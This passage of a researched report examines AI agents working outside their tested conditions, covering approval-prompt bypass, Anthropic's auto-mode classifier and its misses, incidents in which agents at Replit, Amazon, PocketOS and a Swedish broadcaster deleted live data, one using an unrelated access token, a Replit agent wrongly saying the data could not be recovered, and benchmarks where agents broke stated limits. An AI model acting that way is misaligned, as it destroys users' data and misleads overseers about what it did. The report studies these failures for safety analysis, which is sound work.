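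The spread to other professions does not seem to have brought a large rise in failures. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Sessions by people Claude rated as novices reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. But the researchers could not observe what happened after a session. For example, if a lawyer uses the agent to write a program that finds missing clauses in contracts, the program may pass its tests and later fail to flag an important one.

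### How users removed the prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had turned off some or all of its approval prompts, either by running the agent with permissions bypassed or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

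Users also wrote rules that let certain commands run without an approval prompt. In June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost any command. A user who adds such a rule to run one harmless script also permits later scripts that nobody has considered.

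Other agents offer similar choices. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex combines approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox that limits what the agent can access on the computer. Anthropic's figures cover only its own product, and users of other agents may behave differently.

Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts that did appear. They may still have been reading them, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were harmless. The experiment in which paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though people may reject a plan for many reasons other than danger.

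### Automated checks as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check takes over most approvals. Large companies could opt in at first, and Anthropic planned to change their default later. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

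According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as most shell commands and web requests, go to a second language model, which compares them with what the user asked for. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from this model so that a persuasive one cannot influence the decision. A fast first stage tends to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user makes the decision.

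In tests, an earlier version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the second sample was small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had correctly classified the action as dangerous but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission for it.

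Auto mode adds a safeguard for users who had bypassed every prompt, but it gives the agent more autonomy if the user had been reading them all. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. Like the road advice in a car manual, this advice depends partly on users knowing which of their systems it applies to.

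The change could also lead people to hand over more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), but early adopters may already have been more productive. The staged introduction allows a better test. If teams began using Claude Code for different kinds of work after 14 August, and large companies that still had the old default did not, the new default would be a likely cause.

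### Harm in flagged sessions

To support the change, Anthropic compared harm under the two ways of supervising the agent. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database (one that customers or staff depend on). The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

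These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session. The following example uses Anthropic's two percentages, but the numbers of sessions are invented.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

In this example, auto mode looks safer among flagged sessions but is slightly more dangerous overall. The result would reverse this way if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. Users also chose their own mode during those months, and those working on live systems may have preferred to approve actions by hand. The comparison is modest evidence that automated checks prevent some harm, but it does not show whether greater autonomy leads people to give the agent new kinds of work.

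### The Replit database

Usage records seldom show the damage from a particular mistake, so the best evidence on harm comes from incidents. One of the best known involved Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change.

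According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and had built the app and its database entirely on Replit. The agent could therefore change live data as well as write code. This access seems to have come from how the platform worked rather than from a new version of the agent, so the case is a weak example of an upgrade. It does show that a permission can become more dangerous without changing, because a mistaken deletion does little harm while an app is an experiment but much more once it holds real data.

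Lemkin was using the agent for its intended purpose, building an app. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025), because an agent working on the development version had reached the production database. Replit's design had evidently not enforced the separation between development and production that Masad thought necessary.

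Replit then began to separate the two kinds of database automatically. It also improved its system for restoring earlier versions and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin recovered his data, although the agent's messages had indicated that this was impossible. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that Replit had backups and a one-click way to restore a project.

### Amazon's Kiro

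In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it deleted the environment to rebuild it.

Kiro had more tools and autonomy than Amazon Q Developer, the chatbot that Amazon's engineers had earlier relied on to help them write code. Kiro could act on systems by itself. According to the Financial Times, staff treated the AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require for such changes. If this account is accurate, the agent was working without one of the usual safeguards for changes to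 a live system.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also stresses that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. A second engineer might well have rejected the plan to delete and rebuild. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access and adding staff training.

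Some evidence suggests that the pressure Rasmussen describes was present. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the Financial Times report, says that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked whether they did. It also describes an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

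A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was gone before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. Without the internal reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the first draft or the final version was more accurate.

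### PocketOS and a token for another job

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent from the coding company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

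The agent ran into a problem with a login credential, then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups kept with the volume. The next day, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings.

Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent therefore gained this access through a file that nobody had meant to give it. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the company had not made the option obvious, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

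Whether this use was outside tested conditions depends on which system is meant. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Railway had been promoting coding agents and that Crane thought he was using the platform as it encouraged. But the agent called an older part of Railway's interface, built for engineers and their scripts. Abdelwahab writes that agents and less experienced users are stretching the assumptions behind that interface. Railway had also promoted a new server for AI agents the day before the incident, but the agent did not delete the database through that server.

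Crane gives much weight to a text in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The text shows that written rules failed to stop the action, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. A language model's explanation after the event can be wrong, as the Replit agent's messages about recovery were.

Railway later recovered all the data. Its website already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a direct command took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to such commands and to the deletion of backups. These changes would limit the damage from a similar mistake by any person or agent, whatever model the agent used.

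### A television series in Sweden

In the most recent case, little is clear beyond the added access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites sources who told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that someone had given an agent access to a production server, where it deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

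The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", while the programme director blamed a failed backup system. The agent's maker and intended task are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the use was unusual for that product or whether the maker has changed anything. Like crash investigations, these four cases do not show the rate of harm per task.

### Agents without a published domain

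Makers of general-purpose agents publish test results and advice, but they do not specify a validated domain of use as a medicine's label does. The problem Khlaaf described for AI models therefore applies to agents too, and nobody can say for certain whether any of this use was out-of-domain.

Results such as METR's do not fill the gap, because they relate success to how long a task would take a person, which users often do not know in advance. They also do not distinguish a failure that wastes an afternoon from one that deletes a company's records.

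A useful domain for an agent would have to cover which systems it can reach and which credentials it can find, not just which tasks it was tested on. A driver decides when to leave the motorway, and a doctor decides to prescribe a drug for a new disease, but an agent can leave its tested conditions without any decision by the user. The PocketOS agent, for example, was given an ordinary task in a suitable environment and reached the production system by itself.

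Testing what an agent might do is easier with some tools than others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, separates tools that give an agent access to a narrow environment, such as a single service, from those that give it access to a general one, such as a web browser. A tester can check most of what an agent might do with a narrow tool, but an agent with a browser can reach websites that did not exist at the time of the test.

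Supervision is also one of the tested conditions, as in Level 2 driving, so auto-approve can take an agent outside those conditions even when the task stays the same. Anthropic tested auto mode in Claude Code before making it the default there, and used the findings to strengthen the mode in its other products. But the safety data in its August announcement cover only Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the mode works for the different tasks people do in the other apps.

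Results from software work may not apply to other fields. Anthropic points out that people can run a program to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it. People in those fields may be slower to trust agents, but if they are not, they will find fewer of the mistakes than people working on software do.

Without a defined domain of use, researchers measure what is easier to observe, such as whether an action is irreversible or how long an agent runs. These measures help them judge danger, but not whether anyone has tested the use. For example, an agent may have been thoroughly tested for sending routine reminders, even though it sends thousands and none can be undone. Summarising medical records changes nothing by itself, but if an agent does it in a language nobody tested, a doctor may act on its mistakes.

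## How systems can hold themselves to their limits, and what happened where they did

Even when a maker has defined a validated domain, someone has to notice when a task falls outside it. In most of the cases so far, a driver, doctor or developer had to do this, often without knowing the domain's limits. The alternative is domain enforcement, in which the system itself refuses, restricts or stops operation outside its validated domain. This can only work if the system can detect when it has reached those limits.

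### What a machine can check

Some limits are easy to check. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts limited how bright the photograph may be, how far it may be rotated (30 degrees either way) and how far the piece may be shifted within it (5 millimetres). A program can measure these before the model runs and reject any photograph that breaks a limit. But a photograph can pass every check and still show a kind of steel that nobody tested the software on.

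| Kind of limit | Examples | How a machine checks it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly readable | Location, speed, a user's role | It compares a reading with a map, a number or a list | The map or list is out of date, or leaves out what matters |
| Inferable with error | Weather, image quality, the topic of a request | It estimates the condition from indirect signs | False alarms and misses |
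| Unknown even to the maker | A new kind of steel, an unforeseen use of a tool | At best, it detects that an input is unusual | A dangerous input can look ordinary |

Makers often set a limit that the system can easily check in place of a condition that is harder to check. Ford's geofence for BlueCruise confirmed that the car was on an approved motorway, but not that the driver was watching the road. A hospital login can confirm that the user is a doctor, but not that the doctor has read the draft note.

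A system that reaches its limits can restrict what it does instead of shutting down completely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer of software that checks the surroundings before an AI agent acts. In its example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit and allows the others. A corridor is dim but still within the robot's operating limits, so the robot may use it at reduced speed. The layer can also withdraw tools, shorten the time until the next check or hand over to a person. The paper argues for this design but reports no test results, and the layer's decisions depend on how accurately the robot estimates where it is and what is around it.

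### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When a system cannot directly measure whether it is within a limit, developers can compare each new input with those used to test the system. One standard method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an input is, given how its features normally vary together.

The developer first describes each tested input by a list of numbers, often taken from the inside of the model. From these lists the developer calculates the average, *μ*, and a table of how the numbers vary together, the covariance matrix *Σ*. The distance of a new input *z* is then

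*d*(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A photograph that scores 2 on both is unusual, but its scores follow that pattern, and its distance is about 2.1. A photograph that scores 2 on one and −2 on the other is just as far from the average on each number, but its distance is about 6.3 because the combination is so rare.

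The developer then picks a threshold. If the numbers follow bell curves, about 10 per cent of ordinary photographs have a distance above 2.15. A detector with a threshold of 2.15 would accept the first photograph and flag the second. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) applies the same general idea to language models. It treats requests outside an agent's job as unfamiliar inputs and looks for a sign of them in the model's internal activity.

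All such methods detect unfamiliar inputs, but a system may handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on one that looks routine. The developer can measure how often the detector raises false alarms on tested inputs. However, the share of inputs outside the tested conditions that it catches depends on which ones people send, and the developer may have no examples of those.

Detectors can also look for drift, a gradual change in the whole stream of inputs. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider this feasible with existing methods. They think responding to drift is harder, because a maker who retrains the model for the new conditions must also revise and revalidate its stated domain, which is slow and expensive.

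### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if few tasks lie outside the domain. If 50 of 1,000 tasks do, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Inside the domain | 95 | 855 | 950 |
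| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32 per cent, are correct. If 10 of the 1,000 tasks lay outside the domain instead of 50, the same detector would raise 108 flags, 9 of them correct. Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the last few tasks outside the domain does. With 50 such tasks and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of the flags would be correct.

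The detector is still useful, since only 5 of the 860 tasks it lets through are outside the domain. That lowers *q*, the share of use outside the domain, from 5 to 0.6 per cent. Whether the detector is worth using depends on what happens to the flagged tasks. The earlier invented example had failure rates of 1 per cent inside the domain and 10 per cent outside it. If those rates also hold for flagged tasks, refusing all 140 prevents about 5 failures and gives up about 135 successes. Refusal is then worthwhile only if a failure does at least 25 times or so as much harm as a success does good. That may be true of deleting a company's database, but it probably isn't true of a badly worded email.

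Asking the user to confirm each flagged task is less burdensome, but two-thirds of the requests would be unnecessary. Claude Code users approved nearly all permission prompts, and people who see mostly unnecessary requests may well stop reading them.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents respect stated boundaries, shows a similar problem. A second language model, the checker, read the records of the agents' work and flagged violations. An expert audited a sample without seeing the checker's verdicts and found that it had missed none of the violations there. After adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample, the checker had correctly cleared 90.5 per cent of the runs that contained no violation. But only 72 per cent of its flags were right. By these figures, about a fifth of the runs it checked contained a violation. If only 5 per cent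 had, about 36 per cent of its flags would have been right.

### Language models confined to one job

Companies often turn a general model into a single-purpose assistant by writing instructions that list what it may and may not do. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep to such a job. The researchers wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for booking medical appointments. They gave each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions outside it. They also had a language model disguise the exam questions as requests that fit the job.

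The overall score combines the share of proper requests that a model accepts, *A*, with its average refusal rate for plain and disguised outside questions, *F*. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

*S* = 2*AF* / (*A* + *F*)

A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as does one that accepts everything. These are some of the English results, in per cent.

| Model | Accepts proper requests | Refuses plain outside questions | Refuses disguised ones | Score |
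|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |

The best commercial models of 2025 did well at recognising questions outside their assigned role, and newer models may do better. Several other models recognised such questions only when they were undisguised. Answering one outside question also made a model more likely to answer the next. After Llama-3.3, acting as a personnel assistant, answered a single disguised question, its refusal rate for undisguised outside questions fell from almost 100 per cent to 53 per cent.

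Simple reminders helped some models and made others worse. Adding a sentence that told the model to focus on its original instructions raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95, but the same sentence reduced the share of proper requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97 to 57 per cent.

The test measures whether a model stays within its assigned job better than it measures safety. A bank's assistant that answers a physics question does little damage. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that fails this test cannot be trusted with subtler rules, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Ordinary users are also more likely to ask for something just outside the assistant's job than to disguise an exam question.

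Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Beyond Single-Policy*. They wrote rules for assistants at 30 invented companies and composed 900 requests to which several rules applied at once. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask what a company's lunch products contain and which one to eat, when the assistant may describe products but not give personal medical advice. Only the first question is within the assistant's domain, so the right response is to answer just that part of the request.

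Five models made errors on 2 to 4 per cent of requests when the researchers tested each rule separately, and on 16 to 49 per cent when the rules applied together. GPT-5.5 did best. Sometimes the models gave forbidden information, and sometimes they withheld information that the company allowed. Liu and colleagues also put 90 such requests to the public chatbots of three American cities, which handled 44 wrongly.

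The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates do not show how often ordinary customers get a wrong answer. In a smaller comparison, the error rate was 4 per cent instead of 32 when a language model wrote the requests from the raw rules alone. But requests that involve several rules made up nearly half of 1,000 real cases that the researchers labelled, and they led to errors about three times as often as requests that involved one rule.

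The instructions in these tests told the model the limits of its job, but it may be harder for a model to recognise when a request is beyond its competence. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that designs drug molecules. It was given ten requests outside its scope, such as one for a metal-organic framework, a porous material made of metal and organic parts. The agent seldom recognised that it was not built for the kind of molecule requested. Ten requests are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, this failure matters more for out-of-domain use than answering an off-topic exam question does, because the user may take the answer seriously.

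### When the task lies beyond the boundary

An agent with tools can break a limit through its actions as well as its answers. Caldwell and colleagues at the security company dreadnode gave eight models 30 tasks that involved testing websites for weaknesses. In one task, the agent used an ordinary helpdesk account and had to find out whether it could read a restricted ticket. Its instructions forbade changing who owned a ticket, but the only way to get the information was to reassign the ticket to itself.

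Across 1,440 runs with such limits, the agents broke them in 558, or 39 per cent, by direct count. Individual models kept to their limits in 34 to 87 per cent of runs. More capable models did not always break the limits more often. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, but it also kept to the limits in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent for Sonnet. Trinity kept to the limits most often, but it completed only 12 per cent of the tasks even without limits, so inability may explain some of its compliance.

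These rates probably overstate how often agents would break limits in ordinary work, where a permitted route usually exists. The checker's false alarms also inflated them. In 46 runs, an agent obtained the information by a forbidden action but did not hand it in, so counting only completed tasks would have missed these violations. Stating the limits formally rather than in a casual message made no consistent difference.

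Written limits can also disappear when a long-running agent condenses its earlier conversation into a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines what happens when the summary leaves out a restriction. In one case, the user had told an agent not to delete any email and to wait for confirmation. The summary dropped this instruction, and the agent deleted three messages. A mail program that gave the agent no permission to delete would have prevented this whatever the summary contained. Claude Code's automated permission check also works outside the agent, though it relies on a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

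### Proposals for a stated domain

Someone has to define a domain before a system can enforce it. Khlaaf suggested defining an AI system's domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors would go through combinations of these and ask what could go wrong. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier used on patients whose skin tone was poorly represented in its training data. The method can reveal conditions that the definition should include, but a running system would have to infer many of them.

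*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each AI agent a profile, similar to a medicine's label. The profile covers the agent as a particular bank has set it up, including its model, tools and login credentials. It states how much the agent does without a person, its operational design domain, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading records to creating other agents.

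Testers would then give the agent ordinary tasks, tasks near the edge of its domain and tasks beyond it, and record whether it halts, refuses or passes the task to a person as its profile requires. An agent that does market research, for example, should refuse to act on a margin call, which is a broker's demand that an investor put up more collateral. Repeated runs matter because the same agent can respond differently to the same request.

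Under the proposal, a profile would normally lapse when the bank gives the agent a more consequential class of action, puts it to a new kind of use, removes an important control, or changes the model in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. Test results from before the upgrade would then stop counting. Supervision would also have to be verified. If the approval records show that staff accept everything without reading it, the agent would count as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

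Hsu and colleagues published the proposal as a working draft and report no trials. At the proposal's lowest level of assurance, the bank only compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody tests the agent. A bank could therefore hold a profile for every agent without knowing whether any agent would notice when it reached its limits. An expired profile also does not switch off an agent unless the bank connects the profile to the software that grants permissions.

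*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes an earlier check. Before building a feature as an agent, a team would have to record why something simpler would not work. An ordinary program that makes one fixed call to a language model has fewer ways to leave its tested conditions, so there is less to enforce.

### Super Cruise and its growing map

Most experience with built-in limits comes from systems other than AI agents. General Motors has sold Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 driving system, since 2017. It allows hands-free driving only on roads the company has mapped and only while the driver watches the road. Drivers cannot switch it on elsewhere by ignoring a warning.

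GM has widened that limit repeatedly. GM (2022) announced that it would double the network and send the update over the air to suitable cars already on the road. By early 2024 the network covered 400,000 miles, mainly major highways. GM then announced an expansion to 750,000 miles, adding minor highways between smaller cities and towns.

Individual drivers decided whether to use Autopilot on such roads, whereas GM decided for all Super Cruise drivers at once. This prevents drivers from gradually spreading the system's use onto unmapped roads, but GM could still widen the domain faster than its evidence justifies. A GM vice president said that precise laser mapping "gives us an operating domain where we are confident". Such a map can show where the lanes and junctions are, but not how attentive drivers will be on a minor highway or how often something unexpected will cross it.

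The published safety evidence is thin. Customers had driven 34 million miles with the system by August 2022. ABI Research's *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage* gives a later total of more than 160 million, with GM reporting no accidents. GM probably meant no accidents that it blamed on the system. American drivers have very roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, which would mean about 300 crashes over that distance. Motorways are safer than average, but other drivers would still run into some of GM's cars.

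A more useful figure would be the crash rate on newly added roads with Super Cruise on, compared with the rate for the same cars on the same roads with it off. GM could calculate this by opening new roads to part of its fleet first.

St. John and Householder (2026), in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, report that GM's next planned change, in 2028, will remove the driver's duty to watch the road, starting with an electric Cadillac. An analyst they quote expects customers to be more willing to pay for this version because it frees some of their time. According to Compton (2026), in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, the company intends to offer it on more kinds of vehicle. The commercial pressure that Rasmussen described therefore affects the maker as well as users, and a geofence does not reduce it.

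### Medicines with restricted distribution

For some risky medicines, the FDA requires a restricted-distribution programme, in which a pharmacy may supply the drug only if certain conditions hold. Two of these programmes show that the results depend heavily on which condition the pharmacy checks.

Fast-acting fentanyl products for cancer pain can stop the breathing of patients whose bodies are not used to opioids. From 2012, doctors, pharmacies and outpatients had to enrol in a shared programme before a patient could get one. Rollman and colleagues (2019) examined the programme's records in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*. Analyses of insurance claims indicated that 35 to 55 per cent of the patients were not opioid-tolerant, although the label ruled out giving the products to such patients.

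The programme enforced enrolment, which was easy to verify, but enrolment did not show that a patient could safely take the drug. Insurance claims can miss opioids obtained in other ways, so the true share may have been lower. Even the bottom of the range is a serious failure for a restricted drug. In 2020 the FDA tightened the programme by requiring doctors to document an outpatient's opioid tolerance with each prescription.

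The programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, checked directly for the danger it was meant to prevent. Clozapine occasionally causes a severe loss of white blood cells, so pharmacies needed evidence of recent blood tests before supplying it. Doctors could partly override this limit by justifying continued treatment despite a low count. The programme also made it harder for patients to get a drug that often works when others have failed. In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to take part because it had concluded that the programme was no longer necessary, and it later removed the requirement. The label still recommends blood tests, but pharmacies no longer need evidence of them to supply the drug.

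### Speed assistance in the EU

EU law requires new cars to have speed assistance that drivers can override. The system uses road signs or a map to determine the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. Carmakers can choose a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or automatic slowing. Drivers can override the system by pressing the pedal harder, or switch it off until they next start the car. The requirement applied to new models from July 2022 and was extended to all new cars in July 2024, with no change to the driver's ability to override the system.

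One technical reason for allowing overrides is that a car can measure its own speed directly but must partly infer the legal limit, since signs can be hidden and maps out of date. EU rules accept a system that identifies the limit correctly over 90 per cent of a test distance. A car that enforced every reading would sometimes slow to 30 km/h on a fast road.

Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver*, analysed a British trial from before the law, in which 79 people each drove a specially equipped car for six months. For four of those months, the car kept within the speed limit unless the driver overrode it. Speeding fell while the system was active, but drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was most needed, and those who stood to gain most in safety overrode it most.

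That pattern is a serious weakness of overridable limits, because they protect people less in the riskiest situations than the average reduction in speeding suggests. The trial still supports having such a limit rather than none. Its results apply less to the cars now on sale, because many carmakers chose a warning sound, which drivers can ignore without pressing anything.

### Drones, from blocks to warnings

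DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, moved in the opposite direction from GM. For about a decade, its software stopped drones from taking off in or entering certain areas around airports and other sensitive sites. Pilots could unlock some areas themselves by confirming that they had permission, but they had to apply to DJI to unlock the most sensitive ones.

In January 2025, DJI replaced its own map for the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its former no-fly zones became warning zones, where the app alerts the pilot but no longer blocks the flight. American law had never required DJI to block flights there. The company had already made a similar change in parts of Europe. It argued that responsibility belongs to the operator, and that authorities could now identify drones in flight by the broadcast signals that American rules require.

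Under the old limit, a fire crew or a surveyor with official permission could find the drone locked and have to wait for DJI to release it. Someone determined to fly near an airport could buy another brand. The block mainly stopped people who did not know the rules or had not thought about them. A warning may stop some of these people too, since it appears when they are deciding whether to fly.

Evidence from cars is a reason for caution about how many people would heed a drone warning. Fuller written warnings made no measurable difference in Marberger's experiment, and Tesla drivers soon learned to silence reminders. A drone warning differs from these because it concerns one specific, illegal act rather than a general duty to pay attention.

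The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but these reports cannot show whether unauthorized flights increased after DJI stopped blocking its drones from no-fly zones in January 2025. Most do not identify the make of the drone, some sightings are probably not drones, and the number of drones in use changes from year to year. A better measure would be the share of DJI flights that enter the former no-fly zones without permission, before and after the change. It would also need to include flights that the block turned back, because they show how many pilots had tried to enter.

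## Whether systems should enforce their own limits: the arguments and the law

General Motors decides where its customers can drive hands-free, while DJI now leaves American pilots to decide where to fly. Both policies have good arguments for them, and which is better depends on the product.

### Who knows where the limits are

One argument for having systems enforce their own limits is that a maker usually knows more than its users about where a product fails. Ford knew that its adaptive cruise control would often not slow for a stationary car at motorway speeds, and drivers could not have learned this from the manual. The NTSB (2021) also pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that Level 2 systems can already identify the type of road and determine whether it suits them.

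However, a maker may set limits to reduce its legal exposure or testing costs rather than because the product fails beyond them. Drug labels leave out some well-supported uses, so a pharmacy system that refused every off-label prescription would block some reasonable treatment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar choice for makers of AI systems, who decide how broadly to define the scope of their first legal assessment. That decision affects who has to pay for a new assessment when something changes.

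Makers could answer much of this objection by publishing the test results behind each limit. Outsiders could then check whether failures become more common beyond that limit. Where they do, as with Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, the maker's motive for setting the limit matters little.

### Warnings, bystanders and scale

Warnings have worked poorly, as Marberger's experiment and Tesla's reminders showed. But people with a good reason to go ahead can ignore a mistaken warning, whereas DJI's old software could stop an authorised drone from taking off. The weakness of warnings is therefore a good reason for a hard limit only if most of the uses the limit blocks are bad.

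Enforcement can also protect people who never agreed to the risk. The driver at Williston chose to use Autopilot, but Naibel Benavides Leon was simply standing in the path of a car that was using it. The people who arrived to collect rental cars had not agreed to give a coding agent access to their bookings. This argument is much weaker for an off-label cancer drug, where the patient bears most of the risk and can consent to it. Limits can also harm bystanders, for instance by preventing a rescue team from launching its drone.

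A design change can reach every user at once. Tesla's 2023 recall covered about 2 million cars, and retraining that many drivers would have been far harder. But if a maker wrongly marks a dangerous road as suitable, every driver can use the feature there on the same day. The maker can correct the map quickly, but only after someone notices the error.

### Stopping safely and overruling the limit

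A system that stops abruptly can create a new danger. A car that stops steering halfway round a bend may leave the driver too little time to react. An AI agent that halts while moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Makers can avoid much of this danger by having the system check its limits before a task begins, because refusing to start usually leaves users no worse off. If conditions can change partway through, the system also needs a safe way to finish, undo the work or hand over.

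Professionals may also judge a case better than a fixed rule can. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has already tried every approved drug, while the pharmacy's computer may have no record of it. This is a good reason to let doctors overrule a limit when they have relevant facts that the system lacks, but not when the decision depends on what the maker tested, which prescribers often do not know. Drivers' overrides in the British speed-limiter trial also showed that confidence is not a good guide to who should have this power.

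### Displacement to tools without limits

People may respond to strict limits by switching to tools that have none. Participants in the AI Airlock workshop worried about this when they discussed restricting health products. Whether this cancels the benefit of a limit depends on how many people switch and how well the other tool works.

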